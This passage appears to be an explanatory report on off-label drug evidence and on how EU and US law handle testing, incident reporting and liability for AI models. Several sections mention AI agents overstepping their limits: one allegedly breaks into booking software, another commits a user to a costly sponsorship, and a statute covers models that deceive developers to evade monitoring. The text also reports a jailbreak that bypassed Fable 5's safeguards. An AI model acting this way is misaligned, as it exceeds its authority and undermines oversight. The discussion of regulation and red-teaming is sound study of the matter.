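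Doctors catch a harm much faster when it is strange. When they prescribed tiagabine, an epilepsy drug, to people who did not have epilepsy, some of them began having seizures. Kateel and colleagues cite at least 31 cases. Seizures in people without epilepsy are unusual enough to raise suspicion without a trial. Fen-phen, a combination of two appetite suppressants that became a weight-loss craze in the 1990s, damaged heart valves in a way that doctors rarely saw in otherwise healthy women. Doctors reported the damage, and fenfluramine, the drug in the combination that caused it, came off the market in 1997. By then a very large number of people had taken it, because doctors had been prescribing the pair for years.

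Reports of this kind can also accumulate without showing how common a harm is. Europe's reporting system identified 820 serious adverse events linked to off-label use between 2001 and 2004, 130 of them fatal, according to *Off-Label Medication*.

Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, blocked the COVID-19 virus in laboratory dishes, and in the spring of 2020 doctors in many countries gave it to patients with little other evidence that it worked. Researchers were already enrolling hospital patients in large randomised trials, and by the summer they had shown that it did not save lives. Doctors had relied on the same sort of reasoning as with flecainide, but this time they got an answer in months. That was possible only because the pandemic brought enormous numbers of similar patients into hospitals at once and governments were willing to pay for the trials.

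### Trazodone and the trial nobody runs

Trazodone is closer to the ordinary case. The FDA approved it for depression in 1981, and doctors now prescribe it mainly for insomnia. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that at least 85% of the drug's 24 million US prescriptions in 2019 were off-label. Its effectiveness for insomnia is still disputed. Two systematic reviews concluded that it works, but the American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it, and geriatricians worry about falls and confusion in older patients.

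Americans spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia in 2019. A typical trial for FDA approval costs about $19 million, so a trial costing a tenth of that year's spending might have shown whether the drug works for insomnia. One trial doesn't always settle a dispute, and the money isn't wasted if the drug works, but it is hard to defend spending that much every year without finding out.

Trazodone is a cheap generic, so its makers would gain little from a successful insomnia trial and could lose most of their sales after a failed one. Academic doctors have run studies, but many were probably too small to be conclusive, and Kadiyala and colleagues think the studies have mostly added to the confusion. Trazodone has still become the most common prescription for insomnia in the United States, ahead of zolpidem, which the FDA has approved for that use, unlike trazodone.

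## Duties to test, report and correct under AI rules

European law requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them before release, monitor them afterwards, and assess them again when something important changes, whereas no law requires anyone to find out whether trazodone helps people sleep. The European duty covers only large-scale dangers, and a company that builds a powerful harness around someone else's model usually has far fewer obligations. US rules require less and mostly concern what developers must publish and which incidents they must report.

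### Who counts as a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider". A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. An AI system is a model plus the parts that let people use it, such as an interface, and the system can have a different provider from the model. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a "deployer" and has far fewer duties, while someone who uses a chatbot privately has none under the Act.

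In the invented photo-location case, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the system, and the dating site is the deployer. The Act imposes no duties on the member who uses the program to find his former girlfriend, although laws against stalking apply to him.

Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider has in mind, as shown by the instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The start-up intends its product to verify dating profiles. Using it to track down a former partner is misuse, but easy to predict.

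Both definitions matter mainly for high-risk systems, whose providers must assess foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. The Act lists these uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring. Verifying dating profiles from holiday pictures is probably not on the list, so the start-up may have no duty under these rules to assess the risk of stalking, even if it could foresee it.

Under Article 25, another company takes over the role of provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job candidates. The employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks every result.

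EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties. According to Riegler and colleagues, the duties will now apply from December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until the duties apply, the personnel department can formally become a provider but have to do little as a result.

### What the developer of a capable model owes

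Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 53, a developer must document how it trained and tested such a model, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Some open-weight models are exempt from these duties.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Releasing the weights openly does not remove these duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

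The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. A developer that does not follow it has to show the Commission that it meets its legal duties some other way. The chapter on dangerous capabilities is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies and named o3 as an example of a covered model.

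The Code addresses much of what makes test scores misleading. Developers who sign it must consider the software that others might foreseeably build around a model and the computing power available to run it. They must test for known dangers and also do open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. They must tell the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and compare the risk with safeguards against the risk with the model "fully elicited". They must also leave a safety margin for abilities their tests may have missed, though the Code doesn't specify how large it should be.

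After release, signatories must keep gathering information about what the model can do. The Code's suggestions include rewards for finding flaws, public leaderboards, and watching forums, social media and software repositories. Reading social media would have been enough to discover, within a day, that o3 could work out where photos were taken. Signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

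If a discovery undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must update its report to the AI Office. Grounds for an update include new tools, more computing time per task, a change in how others build the model into their systems, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

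The deadlines are much stricter once harm has occurred. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. For a dangerous ability that has not yet caused harm, the developer only has to update its report within a "reasonable amount of time". A user could publish a working method for using the ability within hours, before the developer updates its report.

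The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so none of these duties applied when users discovered that it could work out where photographs were taken.

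It is also doubtful that the Article 55 duties would have covered that ability. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights such as privacy, but only if the harm is specific to the most advanced models and can spread at scale. A lawyer could argue that letting millions of people locate strangers' homes qualifies. A developer could reply that each stalker hurts one person at a time, and that people could already work out where a photograph was taken without AI. There would be no such dispute about help with biological weapons, which the drafters plainly had in mind.

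### The one-third threshold

Many companies adapt models that somebody else trained. If each of them became a provider, a small firm that tuned a model on its own customer letters might have to test it for catastrophic risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid this by reserving provider status for modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission looks at computing. If a developer used *C* operations to train a model and someone else used *M* operations to train it further, the second company becomes the provider of the modified model when

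*M* / *C* > 1/3

For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the second company can't find out or estimate *C*, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission says that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Their documentation duties then cover only the modification, but anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model on this scale also takes on the Article 55 duties.

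A harness can never reach this threshold because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Greenblatt's ARC-AGI method used a great deal of computing to run GPT-4o but none to train it, so *M* is zero, and so is *M*/*C* for any value of *C*. In Donahue's collection of results, changing the harness moved scores by as much as 48 points, but a change of that size would not affect the ratio.

The threshold also does not cover low-cost training that can greatly improve a model. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed often did this for less than 1% of the original training cost, which is less than one thirty-third of the threshold.

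The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risks, so whoever makes the modification should assess those risks. Below the threshold, the original developer remains the model's only provider. This works tolerably well for ordinary harnesses, because the Code already requires the developer to consider foreseeable software. But the model rules don't require anyone to test a model with a harness that nobody could have predicted before people use the two together. The developer has to deal with the combination only once monitoring reveals it.

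The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts. The Commission has said it may revise the threshold, but a lower one would still not cover a harness.

### Looking at consequences as well as computing

Hacker and Holweg would keep a computing threshold but add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. Anyone who modifies a model would ask what could go wrong as a result, and would become a provider if they found a major new risk, however little computing the change took. They were responding to the consultation draft of the guidelines, which already contained the one-third figure. They mainly object that the amount of training is a poor guide to danger, because even a little extra training can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways.

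One of their examples is a company that takes another developer's powerful model and trains it further on hate speech from the web forum 4chan. Under the Commission's approach, nobody would have to assess the modified model, because the original developer did not do the extra training, the resulting chatbot is not a high-risk system, and the extra training takes very little computing power.

Their test can also cover changes that involve no training. They say that connecting a model to a company's document archive would normally leave the company's status unchanged, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might change it. New standing instructions usually don't count as a substantial change either, unless they tell the model to do something like produce hate speech. By the same logic, a harness built for breaking into computer networks could presumably count as a substantial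 change.

Hacker and Holweg would use this power sparingly. In another of their examples, a factory's AI maintenance assistant looks up outdated manuals and a worker gets hurt. They would leave that case to ordinary injury law, because the fault lies in the choice of documents, and testing the model would not have revealed it. They would probably treat the start-up's photo program the same way, since the likely victims are individuals.

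Consequence scanning would work best for dangers people already recognise, such as hacking, and worst for capabilities nobody expects. A company has to carry out the scan to learn whether it has a provider's duties, and a company that scans carelessly will find nothing and conclude that it has no such duties. The computing threshold is crude, but a regulator can check it against records of the computing used.

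Hacker and Holweg also want testing split between the two companies. The developer would test the basic model under standard conditions, and the company that customises it would test the result in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps a copy of the original, investigators can run the same request through both versions to see whether the customisation caused a problem.

### Is the harness builder already a provider?

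One objection to the worry about harnesses is that the Act already covers the people who build them. Whoever builds an AI system around a model and puts it on the market or into service is that system's provider, whether or not the model has changed, so on this view the start-up was already a provider.

Riegler and colleagues reply that many harnesses never go on the market because their builders use them only internally. They add that the rule on substantial modification assumes an existing high-risk system, and it is hard to call a general-purpose model one. They also argue that the duties that do apply to companies building on a model are light, mostly concern information, and do not include testing what the harness lets the model do.

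The point about internal use is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for one's own use. A research group might still fall under the Act's scientific research exemption, but a company using its own harness for business generally would not. The point about light duties is much stronger. The start-up is very probably a provider, but of a system that is not high-risk, so it mainly has to meet some transparency rules. Being a provider does not oblige it to test whether its map-matching program can find a woman who has moved away.

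Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to doing that, at least for security. A manufacturer that builds someone else's component into a digital product must check the component with due care and is responsible for the security of the finished product. Most of these duties start in December 2027. But they concern whether attackers can break into the product, and the start-up's program could be secure and still help a stalker.

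### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, they must also publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

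If a "critical safety incident" occurs after release, the developer has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as harm from a catastrophic risk or an injury caused by a loss of control. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a user discovers a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone, the developer generally does not have to report it.

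New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The shorter deadline helps the state respond to harm, but it does not make developers look for new abilities in models they have already released.

Federal law had not displaced these statutes by October 2026. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Congress could override the states. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would do so in part.

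The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI). The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company keeps testing its released models, but only if the standards call for it.

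### Who had to act in June 2026

The US government had already shown that it could act without a safety law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

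Neither the EU's rules nor California's covered what Amazon should do with that finding. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on the evening of 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. It used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of such controls.

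Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the evidence so far had been verbal. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a new model.

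Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that argument, but its testing gave the argument some support. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tried could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

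Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

An outsider found the problem, the government decided it was serious, and the developer had to fix it. Only the developer's part was covered by clear rules, and those came from an order issued after the fact. Anthropic could comply within hours because it hosted the models. It could also investigate misuse because it had required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, a requirement it admitted hurt its relations with them.

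The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad the finding was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks involving hacking, drafted with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
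- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. Otherwise, the ratings combine into an overall level, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a user had tricked a model into finding the flaw before then, the output would have scored high. The same output would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would presumably have scored 0 too, a result that favors Anthropic, which drafted the scale. The scale is still a sensible way to decide whether withdrawing one model would protect anybody.

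The scale is less useful for deciding whether a capability is harmful. If five companies release models that can work out where a photograph was taken, each can say that its own model adds nothing to what the others offer, even though the woman in the photograph is no safer. The draft covers only hacking, but extending it to other abilities would raise this problem.

### What developers promise about released models

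Developers also state in their own safety policies when they will test again. Companies make these promises voluntarily and can rewrite them, but under SB 53 a large developer that fails to follow its published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The policies differ in what triggers a new review. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing (a measure that also counts better training methods) and after every three months of progress in further training. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements in training and elicitation. Its February 2026 version relies on risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for a new review when the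 company significantly changes how it offers a model, for example by releasing the weights or adding a major feature.

A trigger based on training compute, like the Commission's threshold, misses abilities that outsiders bring out with a harness, because a harness adds no training. OpenAI's examples of what prompts a new assessment are all its own actions, so a user's discovery would not clearly prompt one. A fixed schedule works better here because it doesn't depend on the developer noticing anything, though six months is a long time between assessments when users can find an ability in a day.

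The EU's Code combines both approaches, with updates after important changes and at least every six months. But the six-month rule applies only to a company's most capable models, so an older model that thousands of businesses still use could go years without a scheduled review. The company can also skip an update if a model's capabilities have not changed, though it would be hard to know this without testing.

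Outsiders also have trouble checking whether published test results apply to the model people are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested. Individual scores could be wrong because only one rater assigned them, although a co-author checked the evidence. The researchers also searched specifically for counterexamples and found none.

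DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. It disclosed at least one of these replacements in its public change log, but a business that tested "deepseek-chat" one month could be using a different model the next. A company can also change a filter or its standing instructions without changing the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage outsiders from testing.

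## Who pays for harm under existing liability law

The rules on testing and reporting do not provide compensation for harm. If the member of the dating site uses the photo program to find his former girlfriend and attacks her, he is plainly liable, but he may have no money. She will want to know whether she can also sue the dating site that offered the program, the start-up that built it, or OpenAI, which trained the model inside it.

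In the United States, who pays depends mostly on negligence law, which requires people to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only form of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. To win against OpenAI, the woman would have to show that it owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

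### Negligence, step by step

A company ordinarily owes a duty of care to anyone its conduct puts at risk of physical harm, so it would not matter that the woman had never used ChatGPT. But courts recognise a duty to avoid emotional or purely financial harm only in narrow circumstances. If the man just stands outside her house, and she spends $5,000 on moving again, she may have no negligence claim against any of the companies.

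Ramakrishnan calls such gaps remedial black holes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a small example from Australia. A man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone else to make room. Under the usual American rules, the person who lost the place would probably get nothing from the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if committed by a human.

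Judges can also decide on policy grounds that there is no duty. Car dealers, for example, do not have to check whether their customers have driving licences.

The next step is breach, where a jury asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done. OpenAI had tested an earlier model's ability to work out where photos were taken and had written about the danger, but it published no such test for o3, although one would have been easy to run. OpenAI could answer that thousands of other abilities were just as easy to test, that nobody can test them all, and that most people use this one harmlessly. That answer would be stronger for an ability that took a harness builder months to draw out than for this one, which people could use in o3 just by asking.

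The woman must then show that the missing test led to her injury, meaning that the man would not have found her if OpenAI had been careful. Showing that o3 helped him is not enough. OpenAI could reply that it learned of the ability soon after release, left it in place and demonstrated it at a conference, so an earlier test would have changed nothing. This reply is plausible but risky, because it could lead the jury to decide that the careless act was offering the ability without safeguards.

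Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, since nobody can trace a later injury back through an opaque model to a skipped test. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be more generous, as they have been in other areas. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular type of accident, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

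The harm must also have been foreseeable, and whether a claim succeeds depends heavily on how precisely the developer had to foresee it. Hardly any claim over an unevaluated capability would succeed if OpenAI had to foresee that o3 could recognise one particular beach, while hardly any would fail on this point if it only had to foresee that AI can hurt people. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's view that failures can be foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have predicted the specific one. The rule in *Zuchowicz* also concerns a type of accident.

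If only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, photo location is an easy case, because OpenAI had described the danger in 2023. Users had GPT-6 Astra drive a car around a parking lot. If the car had hit somebody, the case would have been harder, because OpenAI had advertised the model for operating computers. But language models had helped control robots since 2022, so a jury could still find that kind of accident foreseeable.

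Yao accepts that general foreseeability can establish that a developer owed some care, but argues that it does not determine how to divide liability between the developer and the user. Yao would have courts read the interaction log to see who chose the harmful step. One user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at Davos, and overnight it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log in that case would show where the agent exceeded its instructions. In the stalker's case, the log would show that he directed every step, and Yao would then leave the developer's share of liability to the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings.

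OpenAI's best defence may be that the man committed a crime. Someone else's later crime often relieves earlier parties of responsibility, but not if their conduct was careless because it risked that crime. Florida's highest court, for instance, held in 2008 that whoever possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people. A court might well treat working out where a photo was taken differently, since it is much less dangerous than anthrax and far more useful.

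A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A claim over a poorly tested capability would depend less on one person's plans, because the question would be what OpenAI should have expected from its users in general.

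A California statute, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves solely on the ground that the system acted autonomously.

### Chatbots as defective products

The woman could avoid proving carelessness if o3 were legally a defective product. Under strict product liability, a seller pays for injuries caused by a defect, however careful the seller was. Under some tests for defective design, though, courts come close to judging whether the design was reasonable. US courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service.

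In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida became the first court to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her teenage son's suicide. The judge held that the chatbot was a product and dismissed only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

The judge also kept Google in the case, which could affect any developer whose model ends up in someone else's product. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. Google denied designing or managing any part of the app. The ruling is limited as a precedent because a judge has to assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true,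 and because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents claim strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This is a standard test for defective design, described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a rival Google product. If a jury believed that, the shortened testing could itself be the breach of duty.

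OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It said that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness and had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported for Bloomberg.

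In February 2026, a San Francisco judge put *Raine* and other suits under joint management in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve suits in all, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Two days later, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits.

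Suzanne Adams was in a position more like that of the woman in the photographs. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. A California state case concerns her death, and a federal case concerns his. In April 2026 a judge refused to halt the federal case while the state case continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

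In all of these suits, the plaintiffs say that a chatbot behaved badly, but o3 did what its user asked and did it well. Even if a court decided that o3 was a product, the woman would still have to show that it was defective.

### Should developers pay without fault?

Strict liability also applies to activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does these things pays for the injuries that result, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Weil would treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

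Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule of strict liability would make developers pay for too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet. In another example, a university carelessly adapts a model for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The rule would make the original developer pay in both cases, though he expects virtually no court would accept that.

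He also worries, more broadly, that under strict liability developers bear the full cost of the harm but receive only part of the benefit. A developer that pays whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine will train its model to say less about doses, even though most people ask for good reasons. A general subsidy for AI would not help, because the developer would still save money by making the model refuse.

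He also argues that strict liability works badly when a company could not pay for the damage anyway. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. It can choose between three safety programmes. Since it can lose no more than it owns, its expected cost under strict liability is

cost of the programme + chance of catastrophe × $5 billion

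For society as a whole, the last figure is $200 billion instead.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money picks the basic programme. Under negligence, it can avoid liability by taking enough care. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for it and owes nothing more, which is better for it than choosing the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer is better off choosing the basic one and accepting a small risk of bankruptcy. The example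 favours negligence, but less than Ramakrishnan suggests. Compulsory insurance, which Weil says Congress could combine with liability rules, might do more.

Ramakrishnan concedes one advantage of strict liability. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the family should not have to pay experts to work out what went wrong inside the company. He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule within negligence law, which would let a jury find a developer careless solely because its model behaved in a clearly flawed way. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

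Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident is the kind that ordinarily results from negligence. To decide what counts as a malfunction, they could ask whether the behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional wrong if a human had done it, or whether it violated people's clear expectations of safety.

This would help the Raines much more than the woman in the photographs. When o3 identifies a photo's location for a tourist, it is not malfunctioning, and it gives a stalker the same answer. Most unevaluated capabilities are things a model does unexpectedly well, so people harmed by them would usually still have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way.

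Weil's main objection to relying on negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil compares a developer to the driver of an SUV who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

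He also argues that strict liability matters most for people like the woman in the photographs. Dissatisfied customers can go to a competitor, but she was never a customer, so OpenAI loses no sales by leaving her unprotected. Strict liability also does not require regulators to agree, before anyone gets hurt, on how dangerous AI is. He replies to the objection that it would suppress useful products by arguing that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have good reason to build it even if they must pay for the damage.

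Weil has since argued, in a 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, that negligence law offers no remedy when a harmful behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, because there was no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case, *Lance v. Wyeth*, which held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In the cases he found, AI developers all defended themselves by saying that they had been careful, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was unpredictable.

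For unevaluated capabilities, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when the harm comes from a harness that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Under negligence law, the developer would usually not be liable, and the victim's compensation would depend on whether the harness builder was careless and could pay. Strict liability would compensate the victim, but it could make the developer pay for something that other people engineered. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers as long as they consider AI socially useful.

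### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Liability can also discourage testing. If OpenAI had tested whether o3 could locate private homes and found that it could, the woman's lawyers could have used the result to help show that the ability was real and that the company knew about it. Knowledge also exposes a company to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish reckless indifference. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive not to test.

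A company that doesn't test its model still risks liability, because a jury can decide that not testing was careless. Good testing records can also help a company defend itself. But the woman first has to learn what OpenAI failed to do, and it is easier to prove what is in a report than what OpenAI would have found by testing.

Strict liability would not remove the incentive to avoid testing. Test results would still help to prove that the product caused the injury, and Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive could be even stronger because a record of careful testing would no longer be a defence. He concludes that injury law cannot govern the most advanced AI by itself, and that a government body or credibly neutral experts should make sure that developers investigate risks before release. The European duties to test partly meet this need, but only for large-scale dangers.

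### The European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI software, and people in the EU will not have to prove that anyone was careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. o3 is older than that, so suppose that OpenAI releases a successor on 1 March 2027 and that the stalking happens in France.

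The woman could claim for physical injury and for medically recognised harm to her mental health. She could not claim for the loss of privacy itself, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The organisations that hackers broke into with Claude Code in 2025 would have had no claim even if the directive had been in force, because it gives only natural persons a right to compensation.

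She would first have to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(2), courts must consider factors including the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to learn or acquire new features after release, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A harness could well be such a product. A capability that users discover is less obviously a new feature, because the model has not changed. A court might also decide that locating photographs accurately does not make a model defective, just as being sharp does not make a knife defective.

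If she does prove a defect, the man's crime will not reduce the companies' liability, because under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a third party also contributed to the damage. A court may reduce it only for the fault of the injured person or someone they are responsible for. OpenAI's arguments about Adam Raine's own conduct could therefore matter in a European case too, but similar arguments about a stalker would not reduce its liability.

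Liability also depends on whether the manufacturer controls the product. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control while it can still supply updates, and it also controls changes that it authorises others to make. OpenAI, for example, can update a hosted model at any time. Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect lies in software within the manufacturer's control, or in the lack of an update that was necessary for safety.

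Article 11(1)(e) provides a separate defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a developer cannot rely on its own failure to look. The knowledge that counts is what existed when the product was released "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

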